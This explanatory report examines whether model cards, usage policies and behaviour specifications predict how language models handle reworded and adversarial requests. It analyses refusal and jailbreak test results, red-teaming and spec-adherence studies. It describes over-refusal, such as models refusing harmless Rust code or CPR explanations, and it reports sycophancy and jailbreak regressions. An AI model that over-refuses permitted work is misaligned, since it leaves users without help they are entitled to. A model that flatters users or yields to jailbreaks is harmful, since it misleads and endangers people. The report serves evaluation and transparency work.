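# Do model cards predict how models respond to reworded requests?

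## What is a model card, and what kinds of statement does it make?

A model card is a document that a developer publishes alongside an AI model. It describes what the model is for, which uses are out of scope and how the model scored on tests. Its main readers include deployers, the organisations that put someone else's model into their own product or service. A deployer choosing a model for a chatbot wants to know, among other things, which requests the model will refuse. Developers of language models now address that question in several ways, from a single line about intended use to pages of test results. These statements do not all support the same conclusions, partly because of the format's history.

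### A format for classifiers

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card format and was presented at a conference in January 2019. Most of its nine authors worked at Google. Their examples were classifiers, programs that take an input such as a photograph or a comment and return a label or a score. They complained that systematic errors in such programs came to light only after the programs were in use and the people affected spoke up. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets showing how a part performs under different test conditions, but the authors wrote that machine learning had "no standard stress tests" and no standard format for reporting the results.

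"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a record of one to two pages in nine parts. Model Details lists the developer's name, the date, the version and the licence. Metrics explains the choice of measures and thresholds, and Evaluation Data and Training Data describe the datasets. Ethical Considerations covers risks and what the developer did about them, and Caveats and Recommendations covers any remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data. The other three parts, Intended Use, Factors and Quantitative Analyses, are the most relevant to refusals.

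Under Intended Use, the developer lists the model's primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses. The idea of listing out-of-scope uses came from warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Factors are the conditions under which performance might vary. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" discusses groups of people, instruments such as the camera and lens, and environments such as poor light or humid air. It leaves the list open, so factors could include the wording of a request. It asks developers to report which factors could foreseeably matter and which they tested, and to explain any difference between the two. Its sample card for a smile detector lists skin type, lighting and camera among the relevant factors but reports results only for age and gender, because the public dataset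 used had no labels for the rest.

The Quantitative Analyses section gives the results for each factor alone and for factors in combination, with confidence intervals where possible. A single accuracy figure for the smile detector would have hidden two kinds of error. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed real smiles more often in men as a whole.

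The second sample card covers Perspective API's program for scoring how toxic a comment is. The tests used artificial sentences and changed only the word for a group of people in each. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", and version 5 did much better. This is a small test of wording, though on a scoring program rather than a chatbot. The card includes a warning that the sentences were few and very specific.

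So the original card was mainly for reporting measured performance under varied conditions. Mitchell and colleagues asked that test data include challenging cases as well as typical ones. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they listed outside audits and "adversarial testing" as separate tools to use alongside it. In a 2024 survey of model cards, cited in *MetaGAI* (2026), Liang and colleagues found that the evaluation and limitation sections were often missing or incomplete.

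### From model cards to system cards

A smile detector does one task and has no requests to refuse, whereas a language model accepts almost any text, and its developer cannot list in advance what people will ask of it. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it published a model card with GPT-2, an early language model, mainly to alert people to the model's biases. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reproduces this passage from the card: "we don't support use-cases that require the generated text to be true". This is the older kind of intended-use statement, which warned users but did not prevent them from using GPT-2 to write a news report.

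Later models were built into other software, so a description of the model alone no longer covered what people were using. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype system card for Instagram's feed ranking. Meta argued that the same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier could not fully describe either system.

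OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, applied the idea to a chatbot model. It described GPT-4 together with use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. OpenAI also reported that it had trained the model to refuse some instructions, "such as direct requests for illicit advice", and conceded that its mitigations "remain brittle in some cases". The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on OpenAI's image generator, listed ChatGPT's refusals and programs that screen incoming prompts as separate protections. All of these are safeguards, meaning anything that prevents unsafe output. A user who gets no picture may not be able to tell which safeguard was responsible.

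For language models, a system card is usually a longer release report on a model and the safeguards around it, and "card" on its own can mean either a model card or a system card. Companies use the terms inconsistently. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, Google favoured model cards and Microsoft issued "Transparency Notes" that served much the same purpose, with no common structure among them. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (tairc) pointed out that one company may use "system card" for the architecture of an application and another for a model family and the decision to release it. A deployer therefore has to check what each card covers before comparing it with another.

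### Usage policies and behaviour specifications

Two other kinds of document now accompany the model card. One is the usage policy, which sets conditions for customers and users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, forbids customers from building or offering AI tools that give people tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anyone who breaks the rules may lose access.

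A behaviour specification is a developer's published account of how its models should behave, including what they should refuse. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. It has an entry on nearly the same subject, listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* as "Provide information without giving regulated advice". The usage policy constrains the customer, whereas this entry describes what OpenAI wants from the model. OpenAI meant one chapter of the 2025 version to cover every reason for which it intends its models to refuse. But it acknowledged in the *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models did not yet fully match the text, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) it called the document "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today".

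In late 2025 many people mistook a rule for ChatGPT's users for a description of how the model behaves. After OpenAI updated its usage policies on 29 October, social media posts claimed that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. The posters had noticed a line against providing tailored advice that requires a licence. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* quotes a reply from Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health: "Model behavior remains unchanged." PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* traced similar reports about financial advice to a single source that had misread existing terms. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the US law firm Baker Donelson advised organisations using the tools that people could still ask them legal, medical and financial questions. The firm read the revised terms as an attempt to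 limit liability. The prohibition applied to users, so it was consistent with the model still answering these questions.

### Three kinds of statement

Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on a model from an outside developer. The bank is the deployer. Its assistant may explain what a bond is or quote the fees on a fund, but it must not give personal investment advice: it must not tell a particular customer what to do with her own money. The bank's staff go through the developer's documents and find three sentences on the subject. (The sentences and the figures are invented.)

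| Sentence | Kind of statement | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| "Not intended for personal investment advice." | A rule for users | The developer does in fact support or permit that use |
| "The model should refuse requests for personal investment advice." | An aim for the model | The developer does not in fact want the model to refuse |
| "The model refused 97 of 100 requests for personal investment advice." | A measurement | The testers miscounted, misjudged the replies or tested a different model |

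The rule for users remains true however often the assistant misbehaves. If the assistant recommends funds to every customer who asks, the bank may well be in breach of the rule, but the rule is not false. OpenAI's 2026 wording, which covers those who build or offer such tools, would apply to such a bank.

An aim is nearly as hard to refute. Ten thousand recommendations would show that the developer had failed to achieve its aim, not that it never had it. An aim does give some information about how the model will respond, since a developer that wants refusals will probably train for them, but someone has to test the model to find out how well the training worked.

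Only the measurement is a claim about observed behaviour. It is also the narrowest of the three, because it concerns one version of a model, 100 particular inputs and one rule for deciding what counts as a refusal. That rule can change the figure considerably. For example, a reply might apologise for being unable to advise and then name a fund anyway. The judge, the person or model that decides whether a response breaks the test's rules, has to decide whether that reply counts as a refusal. Readers need to know the judge's rule to understand exactly what the 97 refers to.

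Real model cards mix these kinds of statement. OpenAI gives a measurement in the GPT-4 card when it reports that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding one type of false statement on internal tests. The remark about training the model to refuse direct requests describes an aim and a step taken towards it. Sentences such as "the model refuses requests for investment advice", in the present tense and with no numbers, are harder to classify. This one could mean that the model refuses every such request, which a single counterexample would disprove, or that the developer trained it to refuse, which no counterexample could disprove. A deployer does best to read it as an aim until the developer produces the test.

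### One request in four forms

The measurement covers only the inputs tested, so it matters what those inputs looked like. Take one customer with £20,000 in savings and four ways in which she might approach the bank's assistant:

1. She gives the sum and asks which of the bank's funds she should buy.
2. She asks the same thing in Polish, in the middle of a long and misspelt message about moving house.
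3. She asks what her sister, who has the same sum and the same plans, should buy.
4. After a refusal, she asks for a short story in which an adviser picks a fund for someone exactly like her.

The first is a plain request, which states its aim directly. The others are reworded requests, which have the same aim in another form. If the bank's rule is sensible, the assistant should decline to recommend a fund in all four cases.

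A reworded request is adversarial if the person chose its form to avoid a refusal. The second and third requests need not be adversarial, since people also write in Polish or ask on behalf of their sisters for ordinary reasons. The fourth is adversarial in this example, but a novelist could innocently send the same words. The two cases differ in the sender's purpose, which the bank's logs will not record.

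A jailbreak is an adversarially reworded request that gets a model to provide what it refuses when asked plainly. If the bank's assistant refuses to give the customer the recommendation but then writes her a story that contains it, she has jailbroken the assistant. If the assistant would also have answered the plain question, her request for a story isn't a jailbreak, because there was no refusal to get around.

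Suppose all 100 of the developer's test requests were plain ones. The figure of 97 then directly measures only the model's responses to the first form. It may or may not hold for the other three, and you can't tell which from the count, however careful it was. If the developer had treated wording as a factor, in Mitchell and colleagues' sense, the card would give a separate figure for each form.

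Another way to learn about the other forms is red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to do this for GPT-4, and it borrowed a definition of the practice as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". It also ran quantitative tests of how likely the model was to produce various kinds of prohibited content when prompted for them. Red-teamers look for failures rather than sampling what customers send, so their successes can't show how often customers' requests will cause failures. One success on the bank's assistant would prove that it can be made to recommend a fund, but not how many customers will ever get it to do so.

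## What do current model cards report about refusals?

A model card may contain nothing about refusals. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face and sorted their contents into 11 categories. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, but only about 65% included anything on safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. Much of the safety material was superficial.

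Even when a card includes the information, it can be hard to find. The researchers counted 947 different section names across the cards. Information on using a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight. Anyone using a program to compare many cards first has to work out which headings mean the same thing.

Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the documentation of five leading models of 2025 and found that developers emphasised different topics. xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to adversarial requests for Grok 4.1. Meta devoted much of its Llama 4 documentation to environmental footprint, fine-tuning and model compression, along with safeguards. Google covered safety evaluations, training data and architecture for Gemini 3. Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4.5 was the most detailed about the system as a whole, including the risks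 of letting the model act on its own. OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation had the most extensive safety-evaluation sections, including red-teaming by several outside organisations.

### Scoring cards for completeness

Mamirov and colleagues then scored the documentation of 50 models out of 100 points, at a total cost of less than $3. For each item on a checklist, their program searched the web for model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. It passed the results to three language models, and each labelled the item "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The majority label decided the score.

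xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The biggest losses came on deception by the model (148 points across all the models), hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact (124), and child safety (116). Each of these items is worth four points, so 50 models could lose at most 200 on any one of them. On deception, then, they lost about three-quarters of what was available.

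The weights suit a general audit better than a question about refusals. A full account of intended use earns ten points, including three for out-of-scope uses. Jailbreaks are worth four points, adversarial robustness two, and refusals and red-teaming results one each. A developer could therefore earn more points by fully describing its model's intended use than by reporting on all four of these subjects, which total eight.

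There are also reasons to treat the scores with some caution. Mamirov and colleagues write that their checklist has 23 items, but their table of weights has 36. If the search misses a document, the three language models will label its contents absent. The three may also misread a passage in the same way, and a majority vote wouldn't correct that. The researchers say they validated the program on models of many types. This shows that it can handle varied documents, but not that its labels match those of a careful human reader.

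More importantly, a developer can earn the label "detailed" by publishing specifics, even if they are wrong or outsiders can't reproduce them. The results don't have to be good either. A developer could get full marks for the item by reporting in detail how nine out of ten jailbreaks succeeded against its model. To learn what a card implies about refusals, a deployer has to read the numbers and find out how the developer produced them.

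### The tests in two OpenAI cards

OpenAI publishes a lot on safety evaluation, so its recent model cards are a good test case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, covers Sol (the most capable model), Terra (a cheaper one) and Luna (the cheapest and fastest). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September. Together, the two cards include four kinds of test relevant to refusals.

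| Test | Requests | Prompts or attempts | Who or what judged | Filters | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts (July and September) | Difficult conversations modelled on real use, with no split between plain and reworded | No count in the description | Graders, not described further | Off | Share of conversations without disallowed output, by category |
| Simulated traffic (July, Sol only) | Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | Rates per 100,000 replies | Automatic labelling | Off | Forecast rate of disallowed output |
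| Fixed jailbreaks (September) | Adversarial prompts written by other models | No count in the description | Not described | Off | Share refused, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks (July and September) | Adversarial conversations that adapt to the replies | Results for different numbers of attempts | Scored on whether the reply could help someone do harm | Off | Share of cases in which the model withstands every attempt |

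"Filters off" means that OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers and other protections used in ChatGPT. That makes sense if the aim is to learn what the model does by itself. The results are less informative about ChatGPT, where a filter might catch an answer that the model should not have given.

OpenAI took the conversations from its users and the jailbreaks from its own attackers and red-teaming. It describes these sets but doesn't publish the prompts in the card, so a deployer can't rerun the tests from the description.

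OpenAI is more specific about an outside test in the September card. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, supplied 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that, with 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% succeeded against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. These results don't answer the bank's question, because the instructions come from third parties rather than from a user rewording her own request. But knowing the number of attacks and attempts makes the figures easier to interpret.

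Some claims in the cards describe effort or activity instead of results. OpenAI says it spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run these models) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. This suggests that it looked hard, but readers can't tell from the hours how likely a jailbreak is to work. OpenAI also says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Some of the extra blocked activity may have been harmless, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder ordinary users.

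### Why near-perfect scores stop being useful

OpenAI's main refusal test consists of hard conversations because its models had nearly reached the maximum score on easier ones. The technology news site eWeek reported on OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results for an earlier generation of models. An automatic grader gave most of them about 0.99 out of 1 for declining harmful prompts, and gave two versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo slightly lower scores. OpenAI calls a test saturated when it no longer shows meaningful differences between models.

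In another invented example, the bank is choosing between two models that each refuse 99 of 100 plain requests for personal investment advice. When the same requests are reworded as requests for a short story, the first model refuses 95 and the second refuses 60. The models score the same on the plain test, although the second would cause the bank far more trouble. If the plain scores had been 99 and 98, the models would have differed by only one reply, which is too little to base a choice on.

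A saturated test can still identify a model that is much worse than the rest. If a new model refused only 80 of the 100 plain requests, the bank would have good reason to drop it. But once every candidate scores 98 or 99, the test doesn't help the bank choose among them.

OpenAI responded by building Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations representative of difficult examples from real use. It built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Scores are below 0.99 because the test is harder, so lower scores in a 2026 card than in the older results don't show that OpenAI's models have become less safe.

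### One refusal table, line by line

The July card has a table of results on these conversations for seven models. Five of them appear here, with the scores as percentages.

| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 97.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 94.0 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 100.0 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
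| Extremism | 100.0 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Hate | 94.3 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Self-harm (standard) | 98.7 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Gore | 83.1 | 80.0 | 70.8 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Sexual | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 94.4 |
| Sexual/minors | 96.6 | 93.8 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

The table uses OpenAI's "not_unsafe" measure, which a model passes if it produces nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows. A model can pass by refusing or by giving a harmless partial answer, so the scores are not strictly refusal rates. A model that refused every request would score 100 on every line, so the table can't show over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. In September OpenAI renamed the measure "safe completion rate" and added a chart that compares safe handling of harmful requests with helpfulness on legitimate ones.

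The standard is OpenAI's policy, so the table covers only what OpenAI disallows. None of the eight lines concerns investment advice. A model could score 100 on every line and still recommend a fund to every customer who asked, so the bank would need its own test for its restriction on investment advice.

On violent illicit behaviour, Sol's score of 93.4 means that it produced disallowed output in about one conversation in 15. A deployer can conclude that the model on its own sometimes helps with such requests, and that filters are needed to catch those cases. The deployer can't assume that one in 15 violent requests from its own users will succeed, because OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

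The scores on the next two lines, nonviolent illicit behaviour and extremism, are so close to the maximum that the differences may come down to a handful of replies. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations, but the decimals allow a rough estimate. If each conversation counts once, as a pass or a fail, the smallest set that fits all seven extremism scores has 53 conversations. GPT-5.5 would have failed four of them, Sol two, Terra and Luna one each, and GPT-5.4 none. The nonviolent scores fit a set of about 300, in which GPT-5.5 and Sol would have failed four each and Luna two. The real sets may be larger, for example if OpenAI ran each conversation several times. Without an estimate of the statistical error, deployers should be cautious about choosing Luna over Sol based on these two lines.

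Scores on the hate line rose from 80.8 for GPT-5.1, one of the two models that the table above omits, to 100 for GPT-5.5. The newer models do handle these particular conversations better, but some of the improvement may come from how OpenAI selected the conversations. It built the set around its models' shortcomings, which lowered the scores of whichever models it used to find them. The scores also can't be compared with those in earlier cards, because OpenAI has since merged a separate harassment category into this one.

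The self-harm result is labelled "standard", and OpenAI has a separate test in which a simulated user talks to the model at length. According to OpenAI's September card, the standard evaluations check only the model's final response, while the simulated conversations count a violation in any of its replies. This difference probably matters little to a bank, but for a company building a companionship app, where people may talk for hours, the standard score of 94.5 is less relevant than the result from the simulated conversations.

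Gore is the only category in which OpenAI says the new models did worse. Sol scored 70.8, down from GPT-5.5's 80.0, and Luna failed about four in ten conversations. Earlier cards called this category "violence", which could mislead readers who remember that name. The category covers graphic or gratuitously gory content and excludes violent role-play and help with committing violence. A deployer may therefore conclude that the GPT-5.6 models are more likely to write gory descriptions in conversations like these, but not that they are more likely to help someone hurt another person. OpenAI restricts gore further in ChatGPT for users it believes may be under 18, but a homework helper that another firm builds on Luna may not have the same protection.

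Gore is also the only category in which Sol scored higher than Terra. Terra, the cheaper model, scored higher in the other seven, usually by a little. A deployer can't assume that the most capable model in a family will be the least likely to produce disallowed content.

The scores in the last two lines both improved from GPT-5.5 to Sol, though the score for sexual content rose only from 94.4 to 94.8. On a second measurement of sexual content in the July card, Sol did worse than GPT-5.5.

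### From hard cases to ordinary traffic

OpenAI also tried to forecast how often Sol would produce disallowed content in everyday use. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, discarded the final reply in each and had Sol write a new one. A program then labelled the new replies. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 through the same process so that it could compare the two models fairly.

The forecast for disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol. Sol did very slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the hard conversations but worse on the simulated everyday ones. A model can improve on difficult cases and get worse on common ones. Chance could also explain the rise, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold (0.1) and didn't adjust for testing many categories at once. Either way, the row in the refusal table was a poor guide to the direction of change in ordinary use.

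The two methods also give very different figures. Sol failed 1.8% of the hard conversations about hate, a category that now includes harassment. In the simulation, OpenAI expected about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies to break its harassment policy, or less than 0.01%. The second figure covers ChatGPT users in general, most of whom are not asking for anything hateful. Neither figure measures the chance that a user who asks for harassing content will get it.

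OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and comparing the results with what it had done in them. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, which is fairly good for events this uncommon, and larger errors were mostly in the rarer categories. But the conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and OpenAI left out any that included images or other media. A bank's customers will ask about different things, and perhaps more of them will have a reason to challenge the bank's particular restriction.

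### Requests written to get past a refusal

The scores described so far combine plain and reworded requests in unknown proportions. To learn how a model responds to adversarial wording, a deployer has to use the jailbreak test results. The September card includes two such tests.

For the fixed test, OpenAI assembled adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Other models, including an attacker that OpenAI calls GPT-Red, wrote these prompts when instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI then gave every tested model the same prompts and reported the share each one refused.

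OpenAI trained Astra on attacks of this sort, so Astra might only have learned to recognise patterns in its training attacks. To test for this, OpenAI took half the evaluation prompts from an attacker that had not helped produce the training data. OpenAI reports that Astra refused at high rates across the evaluations, which is better evidence than a test using only familiar attacks.

The comparison with older models is harder to interpret. In an article about Astra's development, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of its cybersecurity jailbreaks and Sol refused 59%. If those prompts were collected in the same way as the card's, the test was biased against Sol, because attackers developed the card's prompts against Astra's predecessors and kept the ones that worked. OpenAI writes in the card that it expected the older models to do badly, and warns that their scores don't represent real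 traffic. A deployer can conclude that Astra resists many attacks that work on Sol. Measuring how much harder Astra is to jailbreak overall would require giving attackers the same time and effort against each model.

The multi-turn test uses a more persistent attacker, which reads the model's replies and changes its approach. OpenAI reports how often the model gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's *n* attempts.

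A model's chance of resisting every attempt falls as the number of attempts grows. If it resists each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it resists all *n* with probability *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 99%, the model resists all of ten attempts about 90% of the time and all of 100 attempts about 37% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from a failure, and a model that resists one approach may go on resisting it. Still, a figure of 99% indicates much stronger resistance if it is the chance of resisting 100 attempts rather than one.

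OpenAI plots its results against the number of attempts, so deployers can choose the part of the curve that fits their situation. A customer who wants a fund recommendation might rephrase her question twice and give up, while a criminal seeking help with an attack might keep trying all week. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models in these results too, and that the attackers were quite different from those used in training.

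A deployer cannot tell from any of this how much rewording weakens a refusal. The difference between Sol's 98.7 on nonviolent illicit behaviour and its 59 on cybersecurity jailbreaks can't be attributed to wording alone, because the two tests used different requests on different subjects, and OpenAI selected them in different ways. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester would have to give the same model the same request in its original and reworded forms and have the same judge assess the replies.

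### Figures that last a few weeks

A deployer also has to find the right document. In August OpenAI issued an update on GPT-5.6 with new sections on challenging prompts and jailbreaks. It amended the Astra card on three dates in September. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests after finding a mistake in how it had run them. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists an October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, another for Luna dated 29 October, an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber.

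An older model's scores can change from one OpenAI model card to the next. OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model for comparison, so GPT-5.5's scores in a new card may differ from those published at its release. OpenAI also changes its policies, graders and test conversations over time. For these reasons, it advises readers to compare scores only within a single table.

Newer versions are not always harder to jailbreak. In September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most robust frontier model to date. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, in the card for both models, OpenAI disclosed that their resistance to jailbreaks had regressed during development and that it had responded by adjusting when they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for reporting this plainly and described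 the problem as partly mitigated. A bank that chose GPT-6 Astra for its September jailbreak results would need to check the new results before switching to GPT-6.2.

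## Why does a stated intention say little about a reworded request?

A developer's intention passes through several steps before it affects a reply. The developer writes down what it wants, and staff, contractors or other models turn that text into training examples or ratings. The model learns something from these and applies it to requests it has never seen. In the bank example, the developer may sincerely want its model to refuse requests for personal investment advice, but an intended-use statement covers only the first step. Whether the assistant declines to pick a fund for the customer's sister also depends on the later steps.

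### An intention is not a forecast

"Not intended for personal investment advice" can accurately describe what the developer wants even if the model gives such advice. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model did not behave as its developer intended. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, which was contrary to OpenAI's behaviour specification. OpenAI attributed the problem to how it had weighted different kinds of feedback in training. Anyone who had used the specification to predict GPT-4o's behaviour that month would have been wrong, and the problem appeared without users having to disguise their requests.

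A stated intention is still some evidence, but it is weaker the more often developers of unreliable models publish the same sentence. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all models keep refusing when users reword a request. Nine in ten developers of these reliable models publish an out-of-scope line, and so do eight in ten developers of the unreliable ones. Reading the line should then raise the bank's estimate that the model will hold up from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. The increase is small because the line takes almost no effort to write, whether or not the model is reliable. An honest test result should raise the estimate more, because a developer whose model fails the test has no good result to publish.

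*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes that developers use their system cards to report a test for each behaviour in a specification or explain why there wasn't one. Readers would then have more of these results.

### Departures without an attack

In September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, proposed that a model should at least satisfy its developer's own specification when the developer's own model is the judge. They call this three-way consistency because the specification, the answers and the judgments all come from one company.

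The researchers split each specification into single statements, such as OpenAI's wish that its models be rationally optimistic. For each statement, GPT-4.1 proposed scenarios, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and wrote prompts to fit them. A judge model's scores, from 1 to 5, guided the search for more prompts. They kept 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly across the scores to draw out both good and bad answers, and checked a small random sample by hand. They put the prompts to 16 models from six developers and had judge models mark whether each answer adhered to the statement.

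Only three of the six developers had published a document that the researchers counted as a behaviour specification, so the three-way scores cover just those three developers.

| Developer | Document | Statements | Prompts | Adherence, judged by the developer's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's Constitution (2023) | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec (2025) | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
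| Google | Rules for Sparrow (2022) | 23 | 460 | 64% |

Ahmed and colleagues report consistency gaps of up to 20%. That is roughly the difference between Anthropic's score and Google's, not how far each fell short of full adherence. The shortfall was about 18% for Anthropic, 24% for OpenAI and 36% for Google.

Google's score needs the most caution because Google may never have trained the Gemini models in the test to follow the rules of Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot. None of the scores estimates how often ordinary users encounter violations, because the researchers chose prompts that would produce both failures and successes. The scores changed little when the researchers averaged over judges from all three companies, which suggests that any leniency by a company's model toward its own answers had little effect.

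Some failures seem to be more the fault of the specification than of the model. Under OpenAI's specification, models should help prevent imminent harm but give only disclaimers and generic advice. The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which a person trying to save someone would need to know. Models could also fail while refusing, because OpenAI wanted refusals to be short and free of lecturing, and Claude models often wrote long ones. The overall percentages are therefore not refusal rates. Still, GPT-4.1 scored below its average on the statement about regulated advice, where the bank most needs the model to behave as its developer intended.

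OpenAI has since published its own figures in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 prompts to test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts describe simple, everyday situations and include no tricks, yet even the best model failed to comply on about one in nine. In one example, the company deploying the model has told it to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. A model that writes three has broken the specification. This example is harmless, but the bank's restriction on investment advice would also reach the model as an instruction from the company deploying it.

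Guo and Wolfe didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise, so they warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. The older models were also trained before OpenAI wrote the current text.

Neither test shows whether a model that follows a rule will still follow it when someone rewords the request. Rhodes and Singer (2026) define a measure for this in *BMMS*, a workshop paper from the company Confidential Core AI. They write that a system that obeys a rule under one phrasing and breaks it under a paraphrase "does not have the rule, it has the phrasing". They have not yet measured this, because their prompts vary the pressure on the model as well as the wording.

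Their work also shows how an audit of a specification can miss the refusals that matter most. They left out 88 rules, all but one of them from developers' specifications, because testing them would have meant requesting content that the providers prohibit. The scores also depend on which model grades the answers. When they had other models regrade the same answers, one model's score changed by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

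### Specifications that conflict with themselves

Sometimes no answer would satisfy the specification. Under OpenAI's specification, models should assume that users have good intentions and avoid giving help that could cause harm. If a request has both a legitimate research use and a dangerous one, refusing can break the first principle and helping can break the second.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, and had other models write requests in which the two values conflict. They added versions in which the user clearly favors one value. The main analysis compared 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on over 300,000 of these scenarios. A judge scored each answer from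 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the spread of the scores measured how much the models disagreed. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five are supposed to follow the same text, so if their answers differ widely and all fail, it may be impossible to comply with the text. The judges faulted all five models in 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, and in 5.1% of a sample where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. The figure was 9.7% for the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% for those with the least.

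A shared failure can have other causes. All five models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification, models should present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues attribute the refusals to a conflict between that principle and factual accuracy. Similar training could equally explain them.

The judges also interpreted the specification differently. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the complete specification and reasoned about it before deciding, but any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. In one scenario, a user asked how a bank's loan-underwriting algorithm worked, and the model gave a simplified teaching example. Claude passed the answer, but o3 cited the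 section on regulated advice and failed it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer.

Conflicts like these also affect training. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or give too little guidance, annotators and training algorithms have a lot of discretion over which answers rank higher. The model learns from their choices, which readers can't work out from the specification alone.

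Rewording makes this problem more likely. The customer's plain question about which fund to buy falls under the developer's rule on regulated advice, but her request for a short story also falls under whatever the developer has written about creative freedom. A person who rewords a request may unintentionally turn a case that the specification settles into one that it leaves open.

### Refusals that attach to wording

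A model has to learn even a clear rule from examples. Programmers routinely use the keyword "unsafe" in the programming language Rust. Zhang and colleagues found that several large models refused a request for code that used this keyword, while smaller versions recognised the request as harmless. The larger models had probably learned to treat the word as a sign of danger.

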